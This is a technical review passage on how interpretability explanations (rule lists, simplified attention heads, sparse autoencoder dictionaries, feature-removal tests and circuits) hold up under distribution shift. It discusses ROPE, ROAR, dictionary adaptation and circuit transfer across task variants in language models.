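This reply is strongest when nobody can sample the inputs that matter. A developer who wants to detect deception in situations that have not yet arisen needs some reason to expect that success on today's tests will carry over. A company that uses a probe to spot harmful requests may not need to know why the probe works, because it can test the probe every week on recent traffic.

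Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a disclosure rule borrowed from economics. A paper should state whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For a circuit, the assumptions might be that it includes every route to the behavior, that the intervention doesn't activate a route the model doesn't normally use, and that the chosen score measures the behavior. Their slogan, "Validation is not identification," means that a high score doesn't establish any of these assumptions.

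Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of the ten papers they examined, although six discussed some assumptions. They also report none in a further 30 papers, but the coders for those saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. They couldn't tell whether the main text had such a section, so the larger audit adds little. Those coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (57 percent raw agreement). Since Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, the results don't show how common the problem is.

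The proposal is useful for shift tests whatever the true rate is. A failure on prompts about three people doesn't contradict a claim that a circuit works on prompts about two, but it may contradict a claim that depends on the circuit containing every route the model uses to complete names. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors could satisfy the rule with boilerplate. A paper that lists only "the circuit may not generalize" would disclose a limit, but a tester couldn't use it to choose new prompts.

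### Other inputs and other models

So far only the model's inputs have changed, but researchers also ask whether a finding about one model holds for another. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper reporting that two attention heads in layer 4 of a small model track noun phrases. If someone retrained the model from different random starting weights, there would be basically no reason to expect the heads with the same numbers to track noun phrases, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. The paper could still be entirely right about the original model.

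A broader claim might carry over, but researchers first have to decide what makes two circuits the same. Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* lists five ways in which they could correspond:

| Kind of correspondence | What the two models share |
|---|---|
| Functional | The parts do the same job. |
| Developmental | The parts appear at a similar point in training. |
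| Positional | The parts are in similar layers. |
| Relational | The parts connect to other components in similar ways. |
| Configurational | The parts have a similar arrangement of weights or activations. |

Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the item just before the current one in a text. The test used four sizes of Pythia model, each trained nine times from different random weights. In all four sizes, such heads typically emerged after about 1,000 training steps. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their location was much less consistent. In the smallest models, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so the results don't show that the heads had the same function in each model.

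A claim about when these heads form would therefore have carried over well, unlike a claim about where they form. But even a complete failure to find a mechanism in a second model is evidence only against a claim about models in general, such as "language models complete names this way", and not against an explanation of the first model.

The two questions are easy to confuse when a company updates a hosted model, because its users' inputs may change at the same time. If an explanation's fidelity then drops, the company can test each change separately by running the old model on the new inputs and the new model on the old inputs. If fidelity drops in the first test, the explanation fails on the new inputs. A drop in the second test shows that the explanation doesn't fit the updated model, though it may still have been right about the original.

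## Simplified stand-ins for a model under shift

Some explanations can run in place of the model or one part of it. A rule list can process the same loan applications as a credit model, and a simplified attention head can process the same sentences as the original head. Researchers can then measure fidelity before and after a shift by running both. In a few experiments they also know the model's mechanism, so they can check whether the stand-ins that keep high fidelity after the shift are the ones faithful to that mechanism.

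### Building an explanation for the worst case

The early work here is by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose 2020 method, ROPE, looks for the explanation with the smallest error under the most damaging shift in an allowed set Δ:

choose E to minimize the maximum, over δ in Δ, of the average of ℓ( E(x + δ), M(x + δ) ).

Here ℓ measures disagreement with the model, and δ is a shift that moves every case by the same amounts. Each input can change by at most m, and the sizes of the changes can add up to at most s. With m = 1 and s = 2, for example, an adversary can move two inputs by 1 each or four by 0.5 each. Because the exact problem can be intractable, ROPE lets the adversary choose a separate shift for each case, which makes the worst case at least as bad as it is under a shared shift.

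Lakkaraju and colleagues then tested ROPE on unseen, real-world shifts. One dataset covered 31,000 defendants released on bail in two states. They trained a five-layer network to predict which defendants would commit a new crime, built explanations from one state's defendants, and measured fidelity in both states. They compared ROPE with LIME, SHAP (which divides each prediction among the inputs) and MUSE (which builds a two-level set of rules).

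| Explanation | Fidelity in the first state | Fidelity in the second state |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| MUSE | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The version of ROPE with several rule sets did best in both states. Results were similar for students in two school districts, for patients in two counties, and for other kinds of models.

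The single logistic regression had the smallest drop in the table, but it was wrong about roughly four in ten defendants in both states. On the school data, its fidelity was 0.57 before and after the shift. Ranking explanations by how little their fidelity fell would put this one first, so a small drop is of little use without the fidelity itself.

### Testing against a known mechanism

None of these figures bears directly on faithfulness, because nobody knew how the five-layer network made its predictions. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the "black box" was itself a readable model. They trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, on one state's defendants. They built explanations of it from the other state's data and compared the weights. With w for the model's weights and v for the explanation's,

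coefficient mismatch = √( Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)² ).

A perfect explanation would score 0. ROPE scored 2.69, against 4.37 for LIME and 4.28 for SHAP.

ROPE's objective rewards only agreement with the model's outputs, but ROPE recovered the model's weights better than methods without a worst-case objective. When the black box was a set of rules, ROPE's single rule set shared an average of 6.23 rules with it, compared with 4.39 for MUSE's. These results are the experiments' best evidence that building an explanation to withstand shifts can also bring it closer to the mechanism.

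However, this test was much easier than explaining a neural network. The explanation had the same form as the model, so a perfect match was possible. Unless some inputs are exact linear combinations of others, the probabilities from a logistic regression determine its weights, so an explanation of the same form that matched every probability would have to be faithful. This isn't guaranteed for a network with several layers, because very different internal steps can produce the same outputs.

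The form of the explanation mattered at least as much as the worst-case objective. Lakkaraju and colleagues also built a black box from several logistic regressions, each covering one subgroup of defendants. A single robust regression, which could not express this structure, had a mismatch of 4.73, barely better than SHAP's 4.96. ROPE reached 2.93 when it could fit a separate regression to each subgroup.

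The comparison with LIME may also partly reflect a difference in units. LIME's linear models usually predict probabilities, while the weights of a logistic regression act on log-odds, and Lakkaraju and colleagues don't describe converting one to the other. Suppose a model gives an input a weight of 4. Near a probability of 0.5, the probability changes with that input at a rate of 4 × 0.25 = 1. A LIME explanation that found this rate exactly would still have a mismatch of 4 − 1 = 3.

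Even ROPE's score of 2.69 is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the model's own weights, since the same distance could be a small error or a large one. The experiment also compared methods of building explanations, not individual explanations, so it didn't test what someone relying on a shift test would want to know, whether explanations that lost less fidelity under a shift had smaller mismatches.

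### Simplifying one part of a network

Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, a task for which people have written a transformer algorithm by hand. Given "( [ ] { }", for example, the model should close the round bracket next. The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The trained models seemed to work much like the handwritten algorithm, with the first layer computing the nesting depth at each position and the second using that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

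Friedman and colleagues simplified the second step. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and the best matches receive the most attention. Each query and key was a list of 32 numbers. The researchers used 1,000 training sequences to find the directions along which these lists varied most, and discarded the rest. When they kept only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures.

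On new structures, the original model was still almost always right, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. When it erred, the simplified head tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the one the original head attended to. It had kept the information about whether a depth was odd or even, which was prominent in the queries and keys, but had blurred the exact depth, which familiar examples rarely required.

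Their other simplification needed no data. It gave all of a head's attention to the highest-scoring position, where the original spreads some attention over the others. This "one-hot" version matched the original on both familiar and new structures. When the brackets were nested more than 10 deep, the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the one-hot version slightly more often. In these deeper sequences, the original sometimes gave the correct bracket the most attention but gave the others enough to produce a wrong answer, which the one-hot version avoided by giving the others none.

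People relying on the four-direction version would therefore have underestimated the model's performance on new structures, and those relying on the one-hot version would have overestimated it at greater depth. Both are failures of fidelity, because an explanation that gets the right answer when the model gets it wrong has still mispredicted the model.

Neither version was a spurious behavioral summary, though, because the models did use depth and did attend mainly to the matching bracket. One simplification left out detail that the model needed only on harder inputs, and the other left out an imperfection that caused errors only on those inputs. If Friedman and colleagues had looked only at the overall drop, they might have rejected a largely correct account of the mechanism. The even-numbered errors were far more useful because they suggested which information was missing.

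The results were less uniform on a more practical task. Friedman and colleagues trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code, simplified one attention head at a time, and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement between the simplified and original models was consistently lower in the new languages, but not in Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because the context in real code also helps to predict the right bracket. Agreement fell most when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. Simplifying one head that seemed to do this copying left 75 percent agreement on Java and as little as 61 percent in an unfamiliar language.

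### Agreement with the model and accuracy on the task

The one-hot result depends on keeping two comparisons apart: the stand-in against the model, and the stand-in against the right answers. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured both for networks that predict a number. Write f for the network and g for the linear model that best imitates it. The "linearity score" is the share of the variance in the network's output that g reproduces:

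λ = 1 − (average of (f − g)²) / (variance of f).

On medical insurance costs, a linear imitation of the network scored 0.92, but it explained only 67 percent of the variance in the real costs, compared with 87 percent for the network and 78 percent for a linear model trained directly on the costs. The imitation missed a small part of the network's behavior, but that part accounted for much of the network's advantage in predicting costs.

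Eshbaugh then introduced a shift by training the network to predict California house prices using only districts in the middle 80 percent of incomes. On districts in that range, the linearity score was about 0.65, and the imitation's typical error in predicting prices was 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the network. In the richest tenth of districts, the score was again about 0.65, but the imitation had the smaller error, 0.84 compared with 0.93. Its agreement with the network had barely changed, but the network had become much worse at predicting prices.

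The linear model had not become a better explanation of the network, since it still missed about a third of the variance in the network's output. A tester who judged it by its price predictions would think it had improved relative to the network.

In the poorest tenth of districts, the score fell to 0.29. Eshbaugh takes this to mean that the network is highly nonlinear there, but the score could also have fallen because the network's outputs vary less. If the average squared difference between f and g is 0.10 everywhere, the score is 0.66 where the outputs have a variance of 0.29, and 0.29 where they have a variance of 0.14. Restricting the data to a narrow band of incomes could easily reduce the variance in this way. To tell whether the imitation became worse, we need the average squared difference as well as the score.

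### Sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar text

Sparse autoencoders are stand-ins for a network's activations instead of its outputs. Their dictionary holds one direction for each feature and is used to turn active features back into activations. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts the output of one processing step from that step's input. Both learn their dictionaries from a particular collection of text, so they may fit other text badly.

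Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, propose a geometric account of this failure. On any collection of text, a network's activations are strong along some directions and weak along others. Lim and colleagues take the r strongest directions on the new text and the r most prominent directions in the dictionary. For each set they form the projection Π, which keeps only the part of an activation along those directions. The gap is

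Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0, when the two sets span the same space, to √(2r), when they have nothing in common.

Two results give the gap its meaning. Let M be the average of hhᵀ over a collection of text, where h is an activation written as a column of numbers. The eigenvalues of M give the strength of the activations along each direction. If the dictionary fits the old text perfectly, then

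Δ ≤ (2/γ_old) · ‖M_new − M_old‖,

where γ_old is the difference between the r-th and the next eigenvalue on the old text. This is only an upper limit. If every activation doubled, M would quadruple, but the strong directions would be the same and the gap would stay at 0.

The second result concerns the activation lost by keeping only the dictionary's r directions, beyond what the best r directions would lose:

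(γ_new/2) · Δ² ≤ extra loss ≤ ((λ_max − λ_min)/2) · Δ²,

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues on the new text. Take activations with two dimensions, a strength of 4 along the first and 1 along the second, and r = 1. Keeping the first direction loses 1. Keeping a direction tilted by 30 degrees loses 4 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1.75, so the extra loss is 0.75. Here Δ² is 0.5, and both sides of the formula also give 0.75.

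Lim and colleagues call Δ the "faithfulness gap", but it measures neither fidelity nor faithfulness as defined here. It concerns the directions in which activations are strong, and a network may depend on directions in which they are weak. On new structures, Friedman and colleagues' bracket models needed information that the simplification had discarded as minor.

Their measurements also suggest that the account fits transcoders better than sparse autoencoders. For GPT-2 with r = 64, the reported gaps imply that a transcoder's main directions overlapped with the network's by 73 percent on familiar text and 22 percent on prompts designed to induce false statements. The sparse autoencoder's overlap was only 26 percent on familiar text and fell to 6 percent on those prompts. Two random sets of 64 directions would overlap by about 8 percent. A sparse autoencoder can still work despite poor overlap,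 because its 24,576 directions can together cover all 768 dimensions of the activations.

The proposed repair, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, first rotates the dictionary so that its main directions match the strong directions on the new text. It then adjusts the individual directions to reconstruct the new activations, with penalties for moving far from the rotated version. It does not change the part that decides which features are active. The calculation uses about 2,000 unlabeled activations and takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2, while retraining the dictionary takes about 39 minutes.

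Lim and colleagues tested the repair with two measures. The first, the removal score, is how far the score of the model's answer falls when the 32 most important features are removed, divided by how far it falls when every feature is removed. The second is the change in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. The table gives the results for GPT-2 with a transcoder.

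| New text | Removal score, old and adapted | Change in prediction loss, old and adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from after the model's training | 1.017 and 1.494 | 0.0281 and 0.0167 |
| Financial filings | 1.025 and 1.618 | 0.0201 and 0.0009 |
| Prompts designed to induce false statements | 0.737 and 0.963 | 0.0473 and 0.0014 |

The adapted dictionary also did better than a retrained one on every measure in these three settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, the removal score rose only slightly, from 0.789 to 0.794.

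The removal score is harder to interpret than the improvement in prediction loss. A score of 1.6 on a prompt means that removing 32 features lowers the answer's score by more than removing all of them, and it is unclear why that is a better explanation than a score of 1. The removals also start from the network running on the reconstruction, which may itself distort later processing. The score therefore shows how much the network depends on those features when it runs on the reconstruction, which can differ from how much the original network depends on them.

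Another of their experiments shows that closing the gap is not enough to produce the benefits. On the prompts designed to induce false statements, rotating the dictionary without the second step closed the gap completely, from 7.63 to 0, but the removal score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The second step alone raised the score to 0.85 while leaving a gap of 5.88. Both steps together raised it to 0.96, so about half of the improvement was available without closing the gap. The full method also raised the score from 1.011 to 1.109 on held-out text from GPT-2's own training collection, where there was no shift to repair. That gain is smaller than those in the table, so part of the benefit probably comes from adapting to the new text.

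The fault may also lie in the part that Lim and colleagues leave alone. *At the Edge of Understanding*, an ICML paper, reports that sparse autoencoders detect more concepts in a language model when its inputs are unfamiliar, even if the inputs only contain small typing errors. It treats many of these as spurious concepts that the model actually processes. Alternatively, the autoencoder may decode unfamiliar activations incorrectly, in which case a repair that keeps the same features active will preserve the mistake.

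### Repairing an explanation after the shift

Good results on new data are weaker evidence for an explanation after a researcher has refitted it to that data. Lim and colleagues evaluate on separate prompts, which guards against memorizing particular examples, but those prompts come from the same source as the ones used for the repair. They also choose the number of directions and the penalties separately for each kind of text, using the same two measures on other prompts from that source. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the chosen settings skip the second step.

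The more spurious explanations the repair would turn from failing to passing, the more evidence is lost. In an earlier example, a researcher was 70 percent confident in an explanation and faced a test that 70 percent of faithful explanations and 20 percent of spurious ones pass. Passing would raise the researcher's confidence to 89 percent. If the researcher refits the explanation first, and the pass rates rise to 95 percent for faithful explanations and 90 percent for spurious ones, passing raises confidence to only 71 percent.

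A dictionary leaves a lot of room for such rescues. The one for GPT-2 has almost 19 million adjustable numbers, while 2,048 activations supply only about 1.6 million numbers. The penalties limit how far the dictionary can move from the old one, but they do this whether or not the old one described the mechanism.

Refitting can still be sensible. Someone who wants to read a network's activations on financial filings needs a dictionary that works there, and one fitted to web pages may work well only on web pages. Lim and colleagues also found that features for nationality, first names and professions mostly kept their effects. On new prompts, 93 to 96 percent of the measured contributions to the output had the same sign before and after the repair. But they acknowledge that a feature's meaning may change even if its activity stays the same, because the repair changes the direction attached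 to it.

Researchers should still report the original explanation's failure after repairing it, and they should test the repaired version on a shift they didn't use for the repair. For example, they could test a dictionary adapted to financial filings on medical notes, with no further adjustment. A repair that gives a reason is easier to test this way. "The model uses x1 when x3 is at least 0 and x2 otherwise" predicts the model's behavior on untried combinations of inputs, while a refitted dictionary implies much less about the next kind of text.

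ROPE avoids the problem by preparing for shifts in advance. Its adversary invents changes to the first state's data, so the second state's data remain a fresh test. Researchers can instead change the model itself. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, studied heat maps that highlight the parts of a photograph most relevant to a network's answer. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the heat maps' fidelity score fell from 0.778 at familiar locations to 0.584 at new ones. They then trained networks whose heat maps stay consistent across locations, and accuracy at new locations rose from 46.1 to 53.0 percent. The retrained network may be better to use, but explaining it successfully is not evidence about the original network.

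### When removing features creates unnatural inputs

The shifts so far mostly used realistic inputs, but tests such as comprehensiveness usually create artificial ones by deleting the features that an explanation selects. A model can behave differently on artificial inputs, so its performance may fall because the input is unusual and not because those features are missing.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 percent on ordinary photographs to 0.5 percent when they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with an average color. A new network trained on such damaged photographs reached 63.5 percent. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

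"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a procedure that removes the pixels ranked as most important from every image, trains a new network on the result, and measures how far accuracy falls. The paper also tested a ranking that put the informative inputs last, using an artificial task in which only 4 of 16 inputs were informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until informative inputs were removed. On real photographs, many popular methods for ranking pixels did no better than a random ranking.

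Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the new network may work differently from the one under test. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) objects that the results then don't apply to the deployed model, and that the test can't distinguish a bad explanation from redundant data. Suppose a model uses only x2, and x1 always equals x2. If a tester deletes x2 and trains a new model, that model can use x1 and lose no accuracy, so an explanation that correctly identified x2 as important to the original model would appear wrong.

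Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that a ranking's score can also improve without the ranking containing any more information about the model. They blurred the maps of important pixels, using no information about the network or the image. This improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because blurring makes the deleted pixels clump together. On photographs of birds, retrained networks were right 71 percent of the time when a random half of the pixels was deleted, but only 28 percent of the time when the deleted half was a random rectangle, even though neither deletion depended on what the network used.

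Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question the original objection. They argue that when someone replaces features and a given trained model's confidence falls, the replacement is unambiguously the cause, and that asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model. They worry instead that the model never learned how to treat the altered input, so its response may depend on its random initialization. Suppose a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a tester replaces the word with a blank marker. The marker never appeared in training, but the network's output for it determines how important every word appears.

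Hase and colleagues' reply is right about the mechanism, because a response to a strange input is still a fact about the model. But that response is much less useful as evidence about how the model handles ordinary inputs, which are usually what the explanation covers.

Their remedy is to include inputs with randomly deleted words in the original training, so that the model people use is also the model they test. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average and made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing words. It also changed explanations' scores. On a set of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues searched at random for a few words that would preserve the model's confidence. With ordinary training, the model was slightly more confident on the best words they found than on the full text, whereas with the new training it was 15 points less confident. The earlier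 explanations had looked nearly perfect partly because short fragments produced extreme confidence in a model that hadn't been trained on them.

For a model that is already in use, testers have to choose the replacement carefully. Hase and colleagues found that hiding words from the attention heads, or replacing them with the standard blank marker, did less damage than setting the words' internal codes to zero. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) favors swapping in other natural words, because random noise may stop the model from understanding the task at all. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) scores how typical each altered image is and uses that score to reduce the bias. The choice of replacement can also change which explanation ranks highest. In *GInX-Eval* (2023), which concerns networks that classify molecules and other graphs,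 the scores of explanation methods changed depending on how testers removed connections.

More natural replacements tend to preserve the correlations that the tester wants to break. If x1 always equals x2 in the data, the only realistic replacement for a deleted x2 is the value it had before. The output won't change, so x2 will seem unimportant even if the model uses only x2.

Deleting random words as a control helps to judge the result. If deleting the ten words that an explanation ranks highest lowers the model's confidence by 40 points, and deleting ten random words lowers it by 35, the ranking accounts for only about 5 points. Song and colleagues' rectangles suggest that the random deletion should also have the same shape as the one being tested, for example by removing ten neighboring words if the top-ranked words form a phrase.

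## Circuits across variants of a task

A circuit is another kind of stand-in for the model, built from the model's own parts. Researchers can run it on a reworded or harder version of the task to test whether it describes how the model does the task in general or only how it handles one kind of prompt.

### Finding and scoring a circuit

Most searches start from pairs of prompts. In name completion, the clean prompt might be "When Ann and Paul reached the station, Paul handed a ticket to". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Paul" with an unrelated name, so that nothing marks Ann as the answer. Rai and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

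1. For each pair, estimate how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if one connection carried its activity from the corrupted prompt. This estimate is the connection's attribution score.
2. Average each connection's attribution scores over the whole dataset.
3. Keep the connections at the top of the ranking. They form the circuit.
4. Run new clean prompts through the network with every other connection held at its activity from the corrupted prompts, and compute the circuit faithfulness score.

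As before, m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. The circuit faithfulness score is how much the circuit improves m over replacing everything, divided by how much the full model improves it. Scores usually fall between 0 and 1, but 125 of the 817 that Rai and colleagues list fall outside that range, with a low of −0.85 and a high of 2.49.

Doing step 1 exactly takes a separate run of the network for each connection, which is feasible for the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 but not for the million or so in larger models. Faster methods use slopes to estimate each connection's effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in a connection's activity by the slope of m at the corrupted prompt. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several steps between the two prompts. Suppose a connection's activity rises steadily from 0 to 4, and m rises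 with it one for one until the activity reaches 1, then stays flat. The true effect is 1. EAP uses the initial slope of 1 and estimates 4, while EAP-IG finds an average slope of about 0.25 and estimates about 1.

The averaging in step 2 assumes that every prompt is an example of the same computation. If a connection widens the gap by 2 on half of the prompts and narrows it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is 0 and the search will probably drop it, however much the model relies on it. If the connection matters on only half of the prompts, its average effect is half of its effect on those prompts, and the search may still keep it. The search returns one circuit even if the model uses several mechanisms.

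### Moving a circuit to another variant

To find out how far circuits carry over from one version of a task to another, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: name completion, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt might be "The cup is in box K, the coin is in box M. Box K contains the", with the answer "cup". The variants changed the wording, the number of items or the kind of label. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5 percent of the model's connections, then tested it on 200 other prompts. The models were GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each tested only on tasks it did reasonably well.

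Rai and colleagues then ran each circuit on a second variant that differed in one respect. Some prompts are harder for any circuit, so the fair comparison is with the circuit found on the second variant itself. The team counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit did worse than that one by more than a noise floor. They estimated the floor by redrawing the test prompts at random, and its median was 0.056.

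| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest failures occurred on a task where Qwen had to recall one of eight items. A circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found on the eighth-item questions scored 0.93. In Rai and colleagues' full results, the first-item circuit scored 0.80 on its own questions, although their main text describes a single circuit falling from 0.93 to 0.27.

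The circuit scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about the first seven items and collapsed only on the last. A test on an even mix of all eight positions would have given it about 0.70 and hidden the collapse. The result refutes the general claim that Qwen uses these connections to look up an item in a list, but Qwen may still use them for items other than the last. All three entity-binding pairs in which neither circuit transferred also involved the last position, which suggests that the models may handle that position separately.

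In name completion, three of the four such pairs came from replacing names with labels such as "Person X". In all three models, each circuit failed on the other variant. In GPT-2, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the local circuit. The circuit found on labels scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the local circuit.

Other failures are marginal. On questions about the fourth item, Qwen's eighth-item circuit scored 0.92 and the local circuit 0.98, a shortfall of 0.059 against a floor of 0.053. The floor accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the circuit search, so a second circuit found on fresh fourth-item questions might also have scored 0.92. On questions about the eighth item, the fourth-item circuit scored 0.63 and the local circuit 0.93, a difference much harder to attribute to chance.

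Most pairs transferred in only one direction. In Llama, the circuit for sentences with three people scored 0.98 on sentences with two, higher than the two-person circuit's own 0.90. The two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on three-person sentences. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such cases one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be distinct but share some parts.

Their criterion is also lenient because it counts only low scores as failures. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight items scored 1.98 on lists of two, meaning it favored the right answer almost twice as strongly as the full model did. The criterion counts this as a successful transfer, even though the circuit matches the model's behavior poorly.

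### One circuit can combine two mechanisms

A circuit can also transfer well because it contains a different mechanism for each variant. Rai and colleagues deliberately produced this case by searching for a single circuit on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. The table gives the scores for Llama.

| Prompts used in the search | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
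| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. The third circuit does well on both. Of its connections, 28 percent appear in both of the separate circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent in neither. Someone who had only the third circuit could test it on addition and then on entity binding, find that it scores well on both, and conclude that one mechanism handles both tasks.

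A minority of unusual prompts in the search data can add a second mechanism to a circuit. In GPT-2, a circuit found on repeated sequences alone scored −0.47 on name completion. When name prompts made up 30 percent of the search data, the resulting circuit scored 88 percent as well on that task as a circuit found on name prompts alone.

The result depends partly on the search method. With plain EAP, the circuit from the mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it in effect covered only addition. However, seven of the nine mixtures tested with EAP showed the original pattern. Rai and colleagues conclude that searches can merge mechanisms without this being visible in the score, but don't always do so.

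Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method records which connections have high attribution scores on each prompt, groups prompts with similar records, and finds one circuit for each group. When the data mixed different tasks, every group contained prompts from a single task. Within tasks, the groups largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, although the researchers had supplied the number of variants in advance. For the other 129 pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits found on random groups. The method can therefore identify the clearest differences but provides little information about the one-way cases, which are the most common.

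A researcher who suspects a mixture can also test for it by ablation. If the connections found only in the addition circuit don't contribute to entity binding, removing them from the combined circuit should leave its entity-binding score at about 0.70.

Similar problems can arise within a single dataset. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) states that a circuit that is faithful on a distribution of prompts is also faithful, within the same tolerance, on any subset of them. This is true if the tolerance applies to each prompt, but not if it applies to the average. A circuit that scores 1 on 90% of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.9, even though it fails on every prompt in the remaining 10%. The average also changes with the mix of prompts, as does the average effect of an ablation.

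The prompts a model gets wrong are an important subset of this kind. All three of Rai and colleagues' models completed at least 98.8 percent of ordinary two-person sentences correctly, so errors barely affect an average score. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) looked at errors separately and found that a name-completion circuit agreed with the model on only 14.2 percent of them. Adding 63 combinations of an attention head and a word position raised agreement to 75.1 percent. The original circuit left out much of what the model does when it fails, which matters if the explanation is meant to predict mistakes.

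### Different connections don't always mean a different mechanism

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 had to choose a singular or plural verb. The circuits formed two groups according to the sentence template, with many shared connections within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase the task in endless ways.

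Their finding shows that the search returns different connections for different templates, but it doesn't establish whether the model computes the answer differently. Makou and colleagues had found copying circuits that looked different but worked on one another's prompts. When they repeated part of that study with verb agreement, varying how common the words were, they again found circuits that differed in structure but transferred broadly. This doesn't refute Wu and colleagues, because rewording a sentence is a bigger change than swapping common words for rare ones, but researchers should run each group's circuit on the other group's prompts before concluding that there are two mechanisms.

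Rai and colleagues' figures also show that overlap hardly distinguishes pairs of circuits that transfer both ways from pairs that transfer only one way. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts reached only 0.58, while random circuits of that size would reach about 0.03.

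Part of this instability comes from the search itself. Wu and colleagues reduced it by weighting each slope by how far the connection's activity moves in that step, instead of weighting all steps equally. On new batches of prompts from the same source, the resulting circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

The way researchers run a circuit can also make it seem to transfer better than it does. Some researchers keep every connection that leaves a selected component, while others keep only the connections that the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that the first approach raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A circuit tested that way may succeed on new prompts because of connections that are not part of the explanation.

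On single prompts, extreme scores can be an artifact of the formula. Suppose the full model's gap exceeds the fully replaced model's gap by only 0.1 on some prompt, and the circuit's gap exceeds it by 0.4. The circuit's score is 4, although it differs from the full model by 0.3. If the full model's margin over the replaced model were 5, the same difference would give a score of 1.06. Wu and colleagues found that the worst scores tend to occur where the model's own response is weak, and they regard most of this variation as harmless. Rai and colleagues excluded one pair of variants because the denominator was so close to 0 that the noise floor came to about 1.22.

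### Comparing the importance of every connection

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, ranks all connections by the average change in performance when each is ablated, which avoids having to choose which ones to keep. The similarity between two subtasks is the correlation between their rankings, which is 1 if the connections come in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A model is "circuit stable" on a task if this correlation is high on average across the subtasks.

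Sun applied this to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model with more than 79,000 connections, on addition problems whose two numbers had one to eight digits each. That gives 64 subtasks. With a correlation of 0.6 as the threshold for belonging together, they formed about five families:

- both numbers had the same number of digits;
- the lengths differed by one digit;
- the first number was longer;
- the second number was longer;
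- the second number had a single digit.

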